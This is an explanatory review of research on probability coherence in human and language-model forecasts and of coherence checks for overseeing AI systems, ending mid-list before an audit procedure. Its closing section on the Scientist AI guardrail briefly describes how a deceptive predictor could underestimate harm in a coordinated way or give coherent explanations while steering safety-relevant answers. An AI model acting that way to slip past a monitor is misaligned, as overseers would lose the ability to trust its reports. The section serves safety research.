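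Expertise doesn't seem to explain the link between coherence and accuracy. The forum members were more coherent and more accurate than the others, but the link was just as visible among people who had never played. The forum members also did equally well with cards and with balls. Zhu and colleagues suspect that mental capacity or motivation matters more, because someone who considers more possible deals before answering will be more coherent and more accurate.

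They modelled this with the Bayesian sampler, in which people who draw ten samples are more coherent and more accurate than people who draw one. The model reproduces the main results if most of the forum members draw ten samples and most of the others draw one. The researchers chose these numbers to fit the data, so the model shows only that sampling could produce the link between coherence and accuracy.

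The model may also explain why the study of economists found no link. For the questions used in that study, the model predicts a correlation of only 0.086, which a study of that size would have had about a one in five chance of detecting. The study is therefore weak evidence that no link exists.

### When coherence is a sign of knowledge

The largest gains from coherence weighting come from questions that some people can answer with certainty. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, 58 psychology students judged four statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Thirty students saw related statements separated by all the other topics, and 28 saw them one after another.

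Repair improved the students' accuracy, and coherence weighting improved it substantially further. The most effective version of the weighting left out the complement rule and used only the rule that the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin must add up to the probability for "one of the two". A student who knows nothing and answers 0.50 every time satisfies the complement rule but breaks the addition rule by 0.50, and so gets much less weight.

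Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data with the three weighting formulas and many group sizes. They repaired every student's answers first, so that any further gain came from the weights. In the best case, weighting reduced the mean absolute error by 21.4% compared with equal weights. Averaging with equal weights can't reduce this error on factual questions, because the truth is always 0 or 1, so everyone errs in the same direction.

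The 21.4% is a generous estimate because it is the best result among many combinations and comes from simulated groups of 100 that the researchers drew, with repetition, from about 30 students. Absolute error also rewards exaggeration, and strong coherence weighting tends to select students who are coherent and certain, so part of the gain may come from making the combined answers more extreme. Exaggeration can't explain the whole gain, because the original study also found that weighting helped, and it used the Brier score, which doesn't reward exaggeration.

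Weighting students by coherence worked better when the related statements were far apart. With two students, it beat equal weights in more than 82% of the simulated groups in the spaced experiment, but in as few as 59% when the statements came together. Spacing makes coherence more informative because it is harder to stay coherent when you can't remember your earlier answers. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give matching answers an hour apart without trying, but a student who is guessing probably won't. When the statements appear together, anyone who notices that the numbers should add up can make them do so.

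Weights based on coherence on the other 59 topics worked much less well, bringing almost no reliable improvement when the statements appeared together and only a small one when they were spaced apart. So for general knowledge, coherence is a better sign of whether a person knows the answer to a particular question than of how good a judge the person is. In the poker study, coherence did carry over from one set of questions to another, but the sets were nearly identical in form and required the same kind of reasoning.

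Collins and colleagues then used a task that depends on reasoning instead of memory. In their experiments, 2,858 participants learned how common two species of turtle were on an island and how often each carried certain genes, or received equivalent figures in another form. They had to work out the remaining probabilities, which Bayes' theorem determines exactly. Coherence weighting cut the absolute error by up to 38.0% compared with equal weights. Coherence on one part of the task also helped predict accuracy on another, which would be expected if both depend on knowing how to combine probabilities.

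Four participants answered 0.50 to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent and had an error of about 0.25. They rarely appeared in small groups, but a group of 100 was more likely to include at least one of them, and the harshest weighting then gave that person great influence, so increasing the group from 25 to 100 could make the combined answer less accurate. Milder weights reduced this problem, and Collins and colleagues generally prefer the exponential formula because it allows them.

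Coherence weighting helped in the turtle task but not with the analysts, although both groups had all the numbers they needed. Mandel and colleagues had suggested that weighting may add little when a task supplies all the relevant information, but the turtle results count against that as a general explanation. The difference is more likely due to the type of coherence measured. The analysts' weights depended only on whether four probabilities summed to 1, which is easy to achieve without using the evidence. In the turtle task, anyone who used the given numbers and stayed coherent with them would reach the right answer.

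### How far do these results carry over to real forecasts?

The guarantee for repair holds in real forecasting whenever the logical relations are right, but the percentages from the experiments do not carry over so easily. The researchers compared the analysts' answers with the correct probabilities, whereas real forecasts are scored against what happens. Projecting four probabilities that sum to 1.65 reduces their summed squared error by about 0.11 under either scoring method. But even the four correct probabilities would have an expected error of 0.66 when scored against the person's actual tribe, because the outcome still depends on chance. The same reduction is therefore a much smaller share of the total error when forecasts are scored against outcomes.

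Mandel and colleagues expect analysts to be less coherent in their daily work than in the experiment, where they answered the four questions in immediate succession, because the links between questions are harder to notice at work. That would make repair more valuable. But they also note that real hypotheses are often vague and may not form a partition, in which case forcing their probabilities to sum to 1 is not guaranteed to improve accuracy.

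*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes a trade-off in which more realistic experiments tend to lack correct answers. Exact numerical evidence allows clear scoring, but investigators rarely have it. Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadians evidence in words such as "likely", along with reports from sources of varying reliability. Without correct answers, they could measure the coherence of the participants' judgments but not their accuracy.

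Studies of real events avoid this problem, and their results for coherence weighting are mostly encouraging. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 judges and found that weighting improved accuracy significantly. The comparison was with forecasts made coherent without weights, so the improvement came from the weights. However, the estimates all concerned one election, and a surprise in one state often comes with surprises in others. The large number of judges makes the result precise for that election but provides little evidence about whether weighting would help in the next one.

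In a much smaller study, 35 students forecast matches in the 1989 World Snooker Championship. Zhu and colleagues checked the study's three measures of coherence by simulating students who answered at random. Two of the measures correlated with accuracy even for random answers, at 0.19 and 0.24, so the students' correlations of 0.22 and 0.39 on those measures are hard to interpret. The third measure did not correlate with accuracy for random answers, but it did for the students, at 0.39.

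*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* used both forecasts and events with known probabilities. Some participants' probabilities came from direct estimates and others from ratio judgments, such as how many times more likely one event is than another. Repair always improved accuracy, as expected from the theorem. More coherent judges were also more accurate, but weighting judges by coherence helped less on unrelated questions than on the questions used to set the weights. Coherence on other topics was also a weak guide to accuracy in the general knowledge results.

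Coherence is also less informative in forecasting than in the moon-landing example, because somebody in the group may know who first walked on the moon, but usually nobody knows who will win an election. A forecaster who gives one candidate a probability of 1 and the other 0 is perfectly coherent, and no weighting formula can distinguish this person from a real expert before the result is known. Collins and colleagues think forecasting draws on both knowledge of the subject and skill in combining probabilities, so coherence could still be useful. They recommend designing the questions so that guesses and habitual answers of 0.50 aren't coherent by accident.

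## Does enforcing coherence make language models more accurate?

Enforcing coherence reliably removes contradictions from a model's answers, but so far the gains in accuracy have mostly been small or absent. Researchers have tried repairing the answers afterwards, reading coherent probabilities from the model's internal activity, and training the model to be coherent. When researchers in one experiment added a penalty for incoherence to training on facts, some models became coherent but did no better than chance on simple reasoning questions.

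### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that repairs the answers of another forecaster, in this case OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. To answer a question such as "Will the bill pass by June?", it takes four steps:

1. A language model writes one or more logically related questions, such as "Will the bill fail to pass by June?"
2. GPT-4o-mini gives each question a probability in a separate query.
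3. The program treats these probabilities as the prices of a logarithmic market maker. It finds the coherent prices that would guarantee a trader the largest profit.
4. It returns the new price of the original question and discards the others.

If GPT-4o-mini gives the question 0.50 and its negation 0.60, the repaired forecast is about 0.45.

The repaired forecaster can still give inconsistent probabilities, because it writes new related questions for each question it is asked. Suppose the original forecaster gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings of a question. For the first wording, the repaired forecaster combines the first two answers and returns about 0.55. For the second, it combines the last two and returns about 0.65. To reduce this problem, Paleka and colleagues run the procedure again on its own output. They prove that if repeated rounds converge to probabilities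 strictly between 0 and 1, violations of the targeted rule shrink to zero.

One round of repairing a question against all ten rules takes 49 model calls. Four rounds would take 49⁴, or almost six million, at an estimated cost of $2,500 per question, so the researchers tested only three rules. The table shows the results on questions from news articles after four rounds. For total probability, they instead repaired each forecast four times in a row, with a new related question each time. Violations are average market-maker profits, and lower is better in every column.

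| Repaired against | Violations of the targeted rule | Violations of the conditional probability rule | Average violation, ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
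| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of the rule it targeted but did not reliably reduce violations of other rules. Adjusting the probabilities to satisfy the negation rule more than doubled violations of the conditional probability rule. Making the probability for each question consistent with the probability for its negation does not make the probability of "A and B" consistent with the probabilities of A and B.

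The Brier score improved in two cases and worsened in the two that involved negation. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repairing incoherent forecasts doesn't reliably improve them.

How the repair combines answers suggests why the rules differ. For paraphrases, it averages the log-odds of several wordings, which should remove some of the variation that wording causes. For negation, it always gives half the weight to answers about negated questions, regardless of the number of rounds. If the model answers those questions less accurately, the repair can make the original forecast worse.

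### The whole set can improve while one question gets worse

These results are compatible with the theorem that projection always lowers the Brier score. The theorem covers the total score for all the linked questions, but Paleka and colleagues scored only the original question. (Their repair also minimizes a logarithmic distance instead of the squared one.)

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that no repair can have such a guarantee for a single question without using correct answers, because the model's original answer might already equal the true probability. The model's other answers can't rule this out, and if it is the case, any change would raise the expected Brier score by the square of the change.

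*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* provides a larger test with a stronger model. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, answered 1,587 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the complement, alternatives that form a partition with it, and a chain of nested events. The average group contained about seven questions. The researchers then projected GPT-5.1's answers onto the set of probabilities that satisfy all these relations.

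Projection lowered the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%, from 0.1517 to 0.1474. The complements alone would probably not have helped, because GPT-5.1 scored worse on them (0.1765) than on the originals. Projecting only a question and its complement gives both the same score, which is the average of their two scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between 1 and the sum of their probabilities. With the published averages, this is 0.1641 − 0.0117 = 0.1524, which is better for the pair overall but slightly worse for the original questions. The gain in the experiment must therefore have come mainly from the partitions and nested events.

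Projection also improved accuracy less than asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score by 6.6% and took only slightly more model calls than answering seven related questions. However, averaging cut violations of the complement and partition rules by only 42%, leaving many contradictions.

The researchers also showed GPT-5.1 the rules and its initial probabilities for each set, then asked it to revise the probabilities. The revised probabilities satisfied every rule, but their Brier score was 4.0% worse. A strong model given the relations can therefore make its probabilities consistent and still make them less accurate. The prompt omitted the reasoning behind the initial forecasts, so GPT-5.1 couldn't check which ones had better support.

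### A lower squared error with more wrong verdicts

Dragonevskiy tested projection on 206 pairs of propositions about real-world facts. Some pairs contained a statement and its negation, and others contained two wordings of the same claim. The answers came from a small model, before any fine-tuning.

| | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and negation | 0.527 | 0.612 |
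| Two wordings of one claim | 0.500 | 0.468 |

The fall in accuracy for the second group is consistent with the theorem, because accuracy here is the share of correct verdicts, while the theorem is about squared error. Suppose a claim is true, and the model gives it a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in the other. At a threshold of 0.5, only the first verdict is correct. Projection changes both probabilities to 0.45, so neither verdict is correct. The summed squared error still falls, from 0.625 to 0.605, because the second answer's squared error falls by more than the first's rises.

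Dragonevskiy used a linear program that minimizes the largest change to any answer rather than the sum of squared changes. The two methods give the same result for a pair of this kind, so the guarantee applies to both groups.

Repair can change the verdicts only for pairs that conflict, such as two wordings that get opposite verdicts, or a statement and its negation that the model both accepts. In a conflicting pair, exactly one verdict is right. After repair, the answer further from 0.5 decides both, so either both are right or both are wrong. If a share f of the pairs conflict, and the answer further from 0.5 is right in a share h of those, accuracy changes by

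f × (h − 1/2).

Repair therefore improves verdicts only if, when the model's answers conflict, the more confident one is right more than half the time. That was true for the negation pairs but not for the reworded claims, where the model was no better than guessing to begin with, so its confidence may not have indicated which answers were right. The fall in accuracy was also about a dozen verdicts at most and could be due to chance.

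This formula is more useful than the theorem when a pipeline applies a threshold to the evaluator's output. An engineer can estimate h from a few dozen labelled cases in which the evaluator gives contradictory judgments.

### Reading coherent probabilities from inside a model

A model might represent probabilities more coherently than it writes them. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tried to recover coherent probabilities from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally. They used the last-layer embedding of the last token in each question.

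They chose questions about dice because the true probabilities are known. One question was how likely eight rolls of a 10-sided die are to total more than 15. They wrote 1,728 such questions for training and 480 for testing, each paired with a question about the complementary event.

The method uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and then restore it. Here the first network, the encoder, compresses an embedding into ten numbers, and the second, the decoder, rebuilds the embedding from them. Training alternates between two tasks:

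1. The encoder compresses a question's embedding, and the decoder must rebuild that same embedding.
2. The encoder compresses the embedding again, and the program reverses the sign of the first of the ten numbers. From this altered list, the decoder must produce the embedding of the complementary question.

In the second task, the first number has to carry whatever distinguishes an event from its complement, since the other nine stay the same. The researchers treat this number, z, as the log-odds of the event, which gives a probability of

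p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ).

Reversing the sign of z turns p into 1 − p, so the two probabilities sum to 1 when the two questions have exactly opposite values of z. In practice the sums are only close to 1, because the encoder compresses the questions separately and doesn't always give them opposite values. The training uses neither the true probabilities nor the model's written answers.

The table shows results on the test questions for Gemma-2-9b-instruct, an open model from Google. Squared error is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true probability.

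| Probabilities | Mean gap from 1 | Correlation with the truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, one question at a time | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Written, then divided by their sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Written together, after reasoning | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the written ones but no more accurate. Their squared error was slightly higher, but the difference was within the range of chance. With Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a weaker model, the mean gap on the training questions fell from 0.24 to 0.07, but the squared error rose by a statistically significant amount, from 0.097 to 0.113.

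Dividing by the sum was just as disappointing. Projection would have been better here, because it can't increase the squared error when the true probabilities are coherent. The mean gap of 0.137 implies that projection would have lowered Gemma's squared error by at least 0.0047, to 0.088 or less.

Gemma became more coherent and more accurate when it saw the event and its complement in one prompt and could reason before answering. Zhu and colleagues made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

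Anyone applying the method to an evaluator would also have to work out which sign of z means "likely". The training can't determine this, because reversing the sign for every question satisfies both training tasks equally well. In Gemma's early and middle layers, the recovered probabilities were reversed, with a correlation of −0.76 with the truth at layer 25. A few questions with known answers would be enough to detect and correct the reversal, but the method would then need some labels.

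### Penalizing arbitrage profit during training

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes training models to reduce arbitrage profit. A program would generate events with known logical relations, prompt the model for their probabilities, and add the resulting arbitrage profit to the training loss. This method doesn't require correct answers. If the profit reached zero, no other test could find a contradiction among those probabilities.

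Andrews suggests asking all the questions in a batch in a single role, such as that of a weather forecaster, because answers in different roles needn't agree. The batch should also include several wordings of the same question, and a second model could search for questions that expose contradictions. The proposal includes no experiment. Andrews stresses that coherent beliefs can still be arbitrary, so the penalty for incoherence is meant to supplement other training signals.

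In earlier work, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (ICLR 2025) also built logical constraints into the training loss. According to Dragonevskiy, their loss depends on a fixed set of facts and rules. Dragonevskiy's loss instead penalizes the model for the most profitable bets that could be made against its answers.

The first of these experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A control version trained only on true and false statements about the world. Another version had the same training plus a penalty equal to the arbitrage profit on two kinds of pair:

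- For a statement and its negation, the profit is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2.
- For one statement in two question formats, a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question, it is |p₁ − p₂| / 2.

The penalty cut the median negation violation to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the control. But average accuracy on new facts was lower, at 0.789 compared with 0.862, and the four training runs differed greatly. One run matched the control's accuracy, while two fell to chance on questions that required chaining comparisons, such as working out that A is taller than C because A is taller than B and B is taller than C. Dragonevskiy found that some models failed by giving everything a probability of 0.5, and others by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the truth.

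The theorem about projection doesn't rule this out. Projection moves the answers to the closest coherent ones, so it keeps most of the information in the original answers. But a training penalty is equally low for all coherent answers, including ones far from the model's original answers.

### Adding a penalty for wrong answers

A second experiment added a Brier penalty, (p − t)², on statements whose truth value was known, where p is the model's probability and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty did not apply to statements about fictional people and objects, because 0.5 can be a reasonable probability for them. Dragonevskiy ran the control and the full version ten times each. A later experiment tested a version with the Brier penalty but no arbitrage penalty.

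| | Before fine-tuning | Facts only (control) | Facts and Brier penalty | Facts, Brier and arbitrage penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violation, median | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between question formats, mean | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | – | 0.848 |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 0.730 | 0.940 | – | 0.914 |

The violation is a profit per unit stake, equal to half the gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities given to a statement and its negation. The sum was therefore typically off by 0.56 in the control and by 0.003 in the full version.

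The Brier penalty explains part of the improvement on negation, because it pushes the probability of a true statement toward 1 and that of its negation toward 0. It did not improve consistency between question formats, where all of the improvement came from the arbitrage penalty.

The gain in fact accuracy, from 0.832 to 0.848, is too small to be convincing because individual runs varied by about 0.03. Nearly all the improvement over the original model came from training on facts, which the control also received. Dragonevskiy reports only coherence for the version without the arbitrage penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty improved accuracy. The experiment shows that a small model can become far more coherent without becoming noticeably less accurate, although two of the ten runs failed the stability test, one narrowly.

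Making a model more accurate doesn't necessarily make it more coherent. Training on facts alone improved the model's accuracy but made it less coherent, raising the negation violation from 0.237 to 0.282.

Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment with other models. Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) also became more coherent, and its fact accuracy was 0.822, compared with 0.776 for its control. Results were less stable with the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Its negation violation fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs ended with a fact accuracy of 0.513, about what guessing would give, and another narrowly failed the stability test. Halving the weight of the arbitrage penalty or raising the weight of the Brier penalty prevented the drop in accuracy, but Dragonevskiy tried each change in only two runs.

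The training pairs came from templates, so the program always had a record of how the statements were related. An evaluator's judgments about free text don't come with such a record. As a step toward that case, Dragonevskiy replaced the exact calculation of the best bets with a small network that had to find those bets. Half the pairs were decoys, such as a statement and the negation of an unrelated one, on which no bet can guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on the genuine pairs, and the model it trained became about as coherent as with the exact calculation. But the decoys still came from templates.

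All of these models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and the training adjusted only a small set of added weights. A frontier model starts out more accurate and often more coherent, so it has less to gain. The instability at 7 billion parameters also means that the same settings may not be safe for a much larger model.

### Does the coherence penalty itself improve accuracy?

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* offers the clearest test because the researchers removed one component at a time. They trained a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. For each question, the reviser reads the whole set of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasons. Its training loss weights three goals about equally: a low Brier score on questions with known outcomes, few violations of the rules, and small changes to the original forecasts.

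| Version of the reviser | Change in Brier score | Change in complement and partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 as the reviser, without training | −5.8% | −18% |

The forecasts were just as accurate without the coherence penalty, since the difference between −9.3% and −9.7% could easily be due to chance. Replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the original question made no clear difference to accuracy either. The penalty made the forecasts more coherent without measurably reducing their accuracy, but it didn't cause the gain in accuracy.

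Most of the gain depended on the reasons. A reviser that saw only the questions and probabilities improved the Brier score by 2.7%, about the same as projection, which requires no training. This suggests that a reviser can learn little from contradictory probabilities alone. A contradiction means that at least one answer is wrong, and the evidence behind each answer can help identify which one.

Even without the coherence penalty, training on outcomes halved the complement and partition violations. Andrews cites a similar finding from 2025, in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions and its arbitrage violations fell, although the training did not target them. Part of the link between coherence and accuracy across models may therefore exist because improving accuracy also improves coherence. In Dragonevskiy's control runs, however, training on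 facts made the model less coherent, so the link also depends on the training data.

### The missing test on frontier evaluators

No published study appears to have taken a frontier evaluator's probabilities for logically related judgments, made them coherent, and scored them against correct labels before and after the change. The strongest model in these repair experiments, GPT-5.1, forecast events rather than judging texts.

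The closest work on evaluators studies smaller systems or simpler relations. Joy measures the accuracy and Brier score of two classifiers, Jev and Laya, on their narrow labels. Each classifier is tested both choosing directly among all the labels and using its probabilities for broad categories to help determine the result. Averaging over two orders, a simple repair that Li, Miao and colleagues tried with Jev, barely raised accuracy.

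If the logical relations are right, the projection theorem lets us calculate a minimum gain in accuracy without running a test. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels summed to 0.71 on average instead of 1, so projection would lower its average Brier score by at least 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 2. For a frontier evaluator that is already nearly coherent, the guaranteed gain is almost nothing.

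The calculation can't show whether repair would correct more verdicts than it makes wrong, or whether it would improve the one probability a pipeline acts on. Answering those questions would require a test with labelled cases. The test should also compare repair with using the same number of model calls to answer the original question repeatedly, since that simpler method did better with GPT-5.1.

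## Can coherence checks help people oversee AI systems?

Coherence checks can show people that some of an AI system's answers are wrong, even if nobody knows the right ones. In a recent test of seven frontier models, answers that conflicted more with a model's other answers tended to be less accurate. But a conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong, and the checks miss any mistake that fits with everything else the model says.

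### Finding errors without an answer key

People have trouble overseeing a model when its answers are beyond their expertise or its forecasts can't be verified for years. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking whether such a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second forecast is only 40%, at least one of the two is wrong, whoever wins. A person only has to verify how the questions are related, which is often much easier than answering them.

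The same problem arises when one model judges another, because someone then has to evaluate the judge. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues that when the correct answers are unknown, logical consistency is all anyone can establish about experts, human or artificial.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't change the score. In 200,000 random positions of this kind, the score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but it put the chance at zero after that move was played.

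These failures were rare but easy for an amateur to recognize. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before scoring made them only three to seven times rarer. A targeted search for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling, so a random audit of a strong system may miss most of its worst contradictions.

The second test used forecasts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Besides negation and paraphrase, it covered quantities that can change in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest, and Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A). The table shows how often the violation score exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the results when the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

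| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% | – |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the score for Bayes' rule is a square root. A gap of 0.04 between the two products gives a score of 0.2, while a negation pair needs a gap of 0.2 to get the same score. The last column shows that a model can learn to pass one check without becoming more consistent on the others.

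In the third test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether 1,560 real defendants should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. People may disagree about who should get bail, but few would defend both decisions.

### Comparing direct answers with rebuilt ones

Those tests showed that models contradict themselves, but did not measure how well a contradiction identifies an inaccurate answer. Potash tested this in October 2026 with questions whose exact probabilities are known. Seven models read short records, such as news sources' past reports, a machine's inspection log or a table of counts. Each model gave a direct answer for the probability of an event. In separate calls, it gave the probability of each hidden state, such as a source being careful or careless, and the probability of the event in each state. The law of total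 probability combines these probabilities into a second, rebuilt answer. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the rebuilt one.

One item describes 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians charged some slowly and some fast, and they didn't choose which at random. The question is how likely a battery picked from all 300 would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly.

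The older line made 54% of the batteries. Among slowly charged batteries, 110 of 139 from the older line kept their capacity (0.791), compared with 22 of 57 from the newer line (0.386). The correct answer is therefore 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

DeepSeek V4-Pro got all of these pieces right, but when asked directly, it answered 0.6735, which is the share of all slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity (132 of 196). That is too high because most of the slowly charged batteries came from the older line, which did better with slow charging. The log-odds are 0.72 for the direct answer and 0.43 for the answer implied by the pieces, so the residual is 0.30. An overseer could have detected this conflict without knowing the correct answer.

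The models rarely made this mistake, and they were almost perfectly coherent on simple items that stated every number. Their probabilities for the possible hidden states typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. Most of the incoherence appeared when a claim had several linked parts and the model had to judge how reliable the sources were. When the records also used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, the mean residual on these claims reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Checking only whether probabilities sum to 1 would have missed nearly all of this incoherence.

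| Model | Mean size of residual | Wording noise | Persistent incoherence | Correlation of residual with error | Rebuilt answer closer to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 49% |
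| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 44% |

The mean residuals correspond to gaps of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.1 for Haiku.

The figures for noise and persistent incoherence come from 60 items that Potash asked in three wordings. Gemini and GLM 5.3 have the same mean residual and similar noise, but more of Gemini's residuals persist across wordings, while GLM's mostly scatter around zero. Averaging over wordings should therefore help GLM more. These estimates rest on 83 comparisons per model, so they are rough, and the ranges for Gemini and GLM overlap. Only Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol had persistent incoherence statistically distinguishable from zero.

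The persistent gaps mostly differed from item to item, so adding a fixed correction to a model's answers wouldn't remove them. Potash compared the three wordings of the same question and found that a model's answers were neither more nor less coherent when the wording drew more reasoning from it.

### What a large residual reveals about accuracy

Within every model, direct answers with larger residuals tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Their average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1.

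Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic. If the direct and rebuilt answers are 0.5 apart in log-odds, they can't both be within 0.2 of the truth, so a large residual means that at least one of them has a sizeable error. If the two answers had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the size of the gap between them would have a correlation of about 0.46 with the size of the direct answer's error. Potash used rank correlations, so the comparison is approximate, but arithmetic alone could produce much of the relationship the study found.

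The residual is still a useful warning because people can compute it without knowing the correct answers. But an error that affects the direct and rebuilt answers equally cancels out. For example, if a model gives too much weight to a source in every call, the two answers may agree and both be wrong.

The warning was also rare for the most coherent models. GPT-6.1 Sol had only 2 residuals above 0.5 out of 130, and DeepSeek had 16, but their average errors were similar (0.34 and 0.37). An overseer who reviewed only residuals above 0.5 would have seen almost none of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers. Some of the error in both models comes from how they translate words such as "usually" into numbers, which a coherence check can't correct.

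When the direct and rebuilt answers conflict, the conflict alone doesn't show which to trust. Overall, the rebuilt answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of cases, so always replacing the direct answer would be a mistake. When the residual was above 0.5, the rebuilt answer was closer in 64% of Gemini's cases but only 28% of Haiku's. An overseer would need labelled cases from the specific model to know which answer to prefer.

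### Consistent probabilities in the Scientist AI proposal

Potash designed the study with a safety proposal in mind, the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of pursuing goals. It could, for example, act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

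Training would aim at the single correct probability for each question, which follows from the data and a prior by Bayes' rule. A perfectly trained system therefore could not choose an answer for its effect on the world, but real training only approximates this target.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that can answer in two ways. A neural network can give a probability directly, which is fast but may be incoherent. Alternatively, a component called the Explainer proposes relevant hidden facts, the network gives their probabilities, and the system averages over them. Potash's study compares the same two ways of answering in ordinary language models.

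Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of causing harm. Two explanations of the situation are equally likely. Under one, the action has a 20% chance of causing harm, and under the other it has none. Averaging gives 10%, so the guardrail should block the action. But if the network's direct answer is 2% and the guardrail uses it, the action goes through. The guardrail's decision then depends on whether the system uses the direct answer or the average.

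Consistency is also meant to make deception harder. If an explanation sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of its statements will be inconsistent, and the training objective penalizes this. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect such predictors to be rare at every level of training loss, and they expect training not to favour them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

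These are theoretical arguments, and the paper doesn't report a trained system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that something inside the network could still produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Coherence also wouldn't help if the data were insufficient to recognize a danger, because even the correct probability given those data would be too low.

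Potash's results show why building such a system from current language models without further training would be risky. A guardrail that averaged over DeepSeek's judgments would have errors that asking the model again doesn't remove. When DeepSeek's answers conflicted, the largest errors were in the probabilities of the hidden states, which the guardrail would use as weights in its average.

### A practical audit

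An organization could check an evaluator's coherence during ordinary use in five steps:

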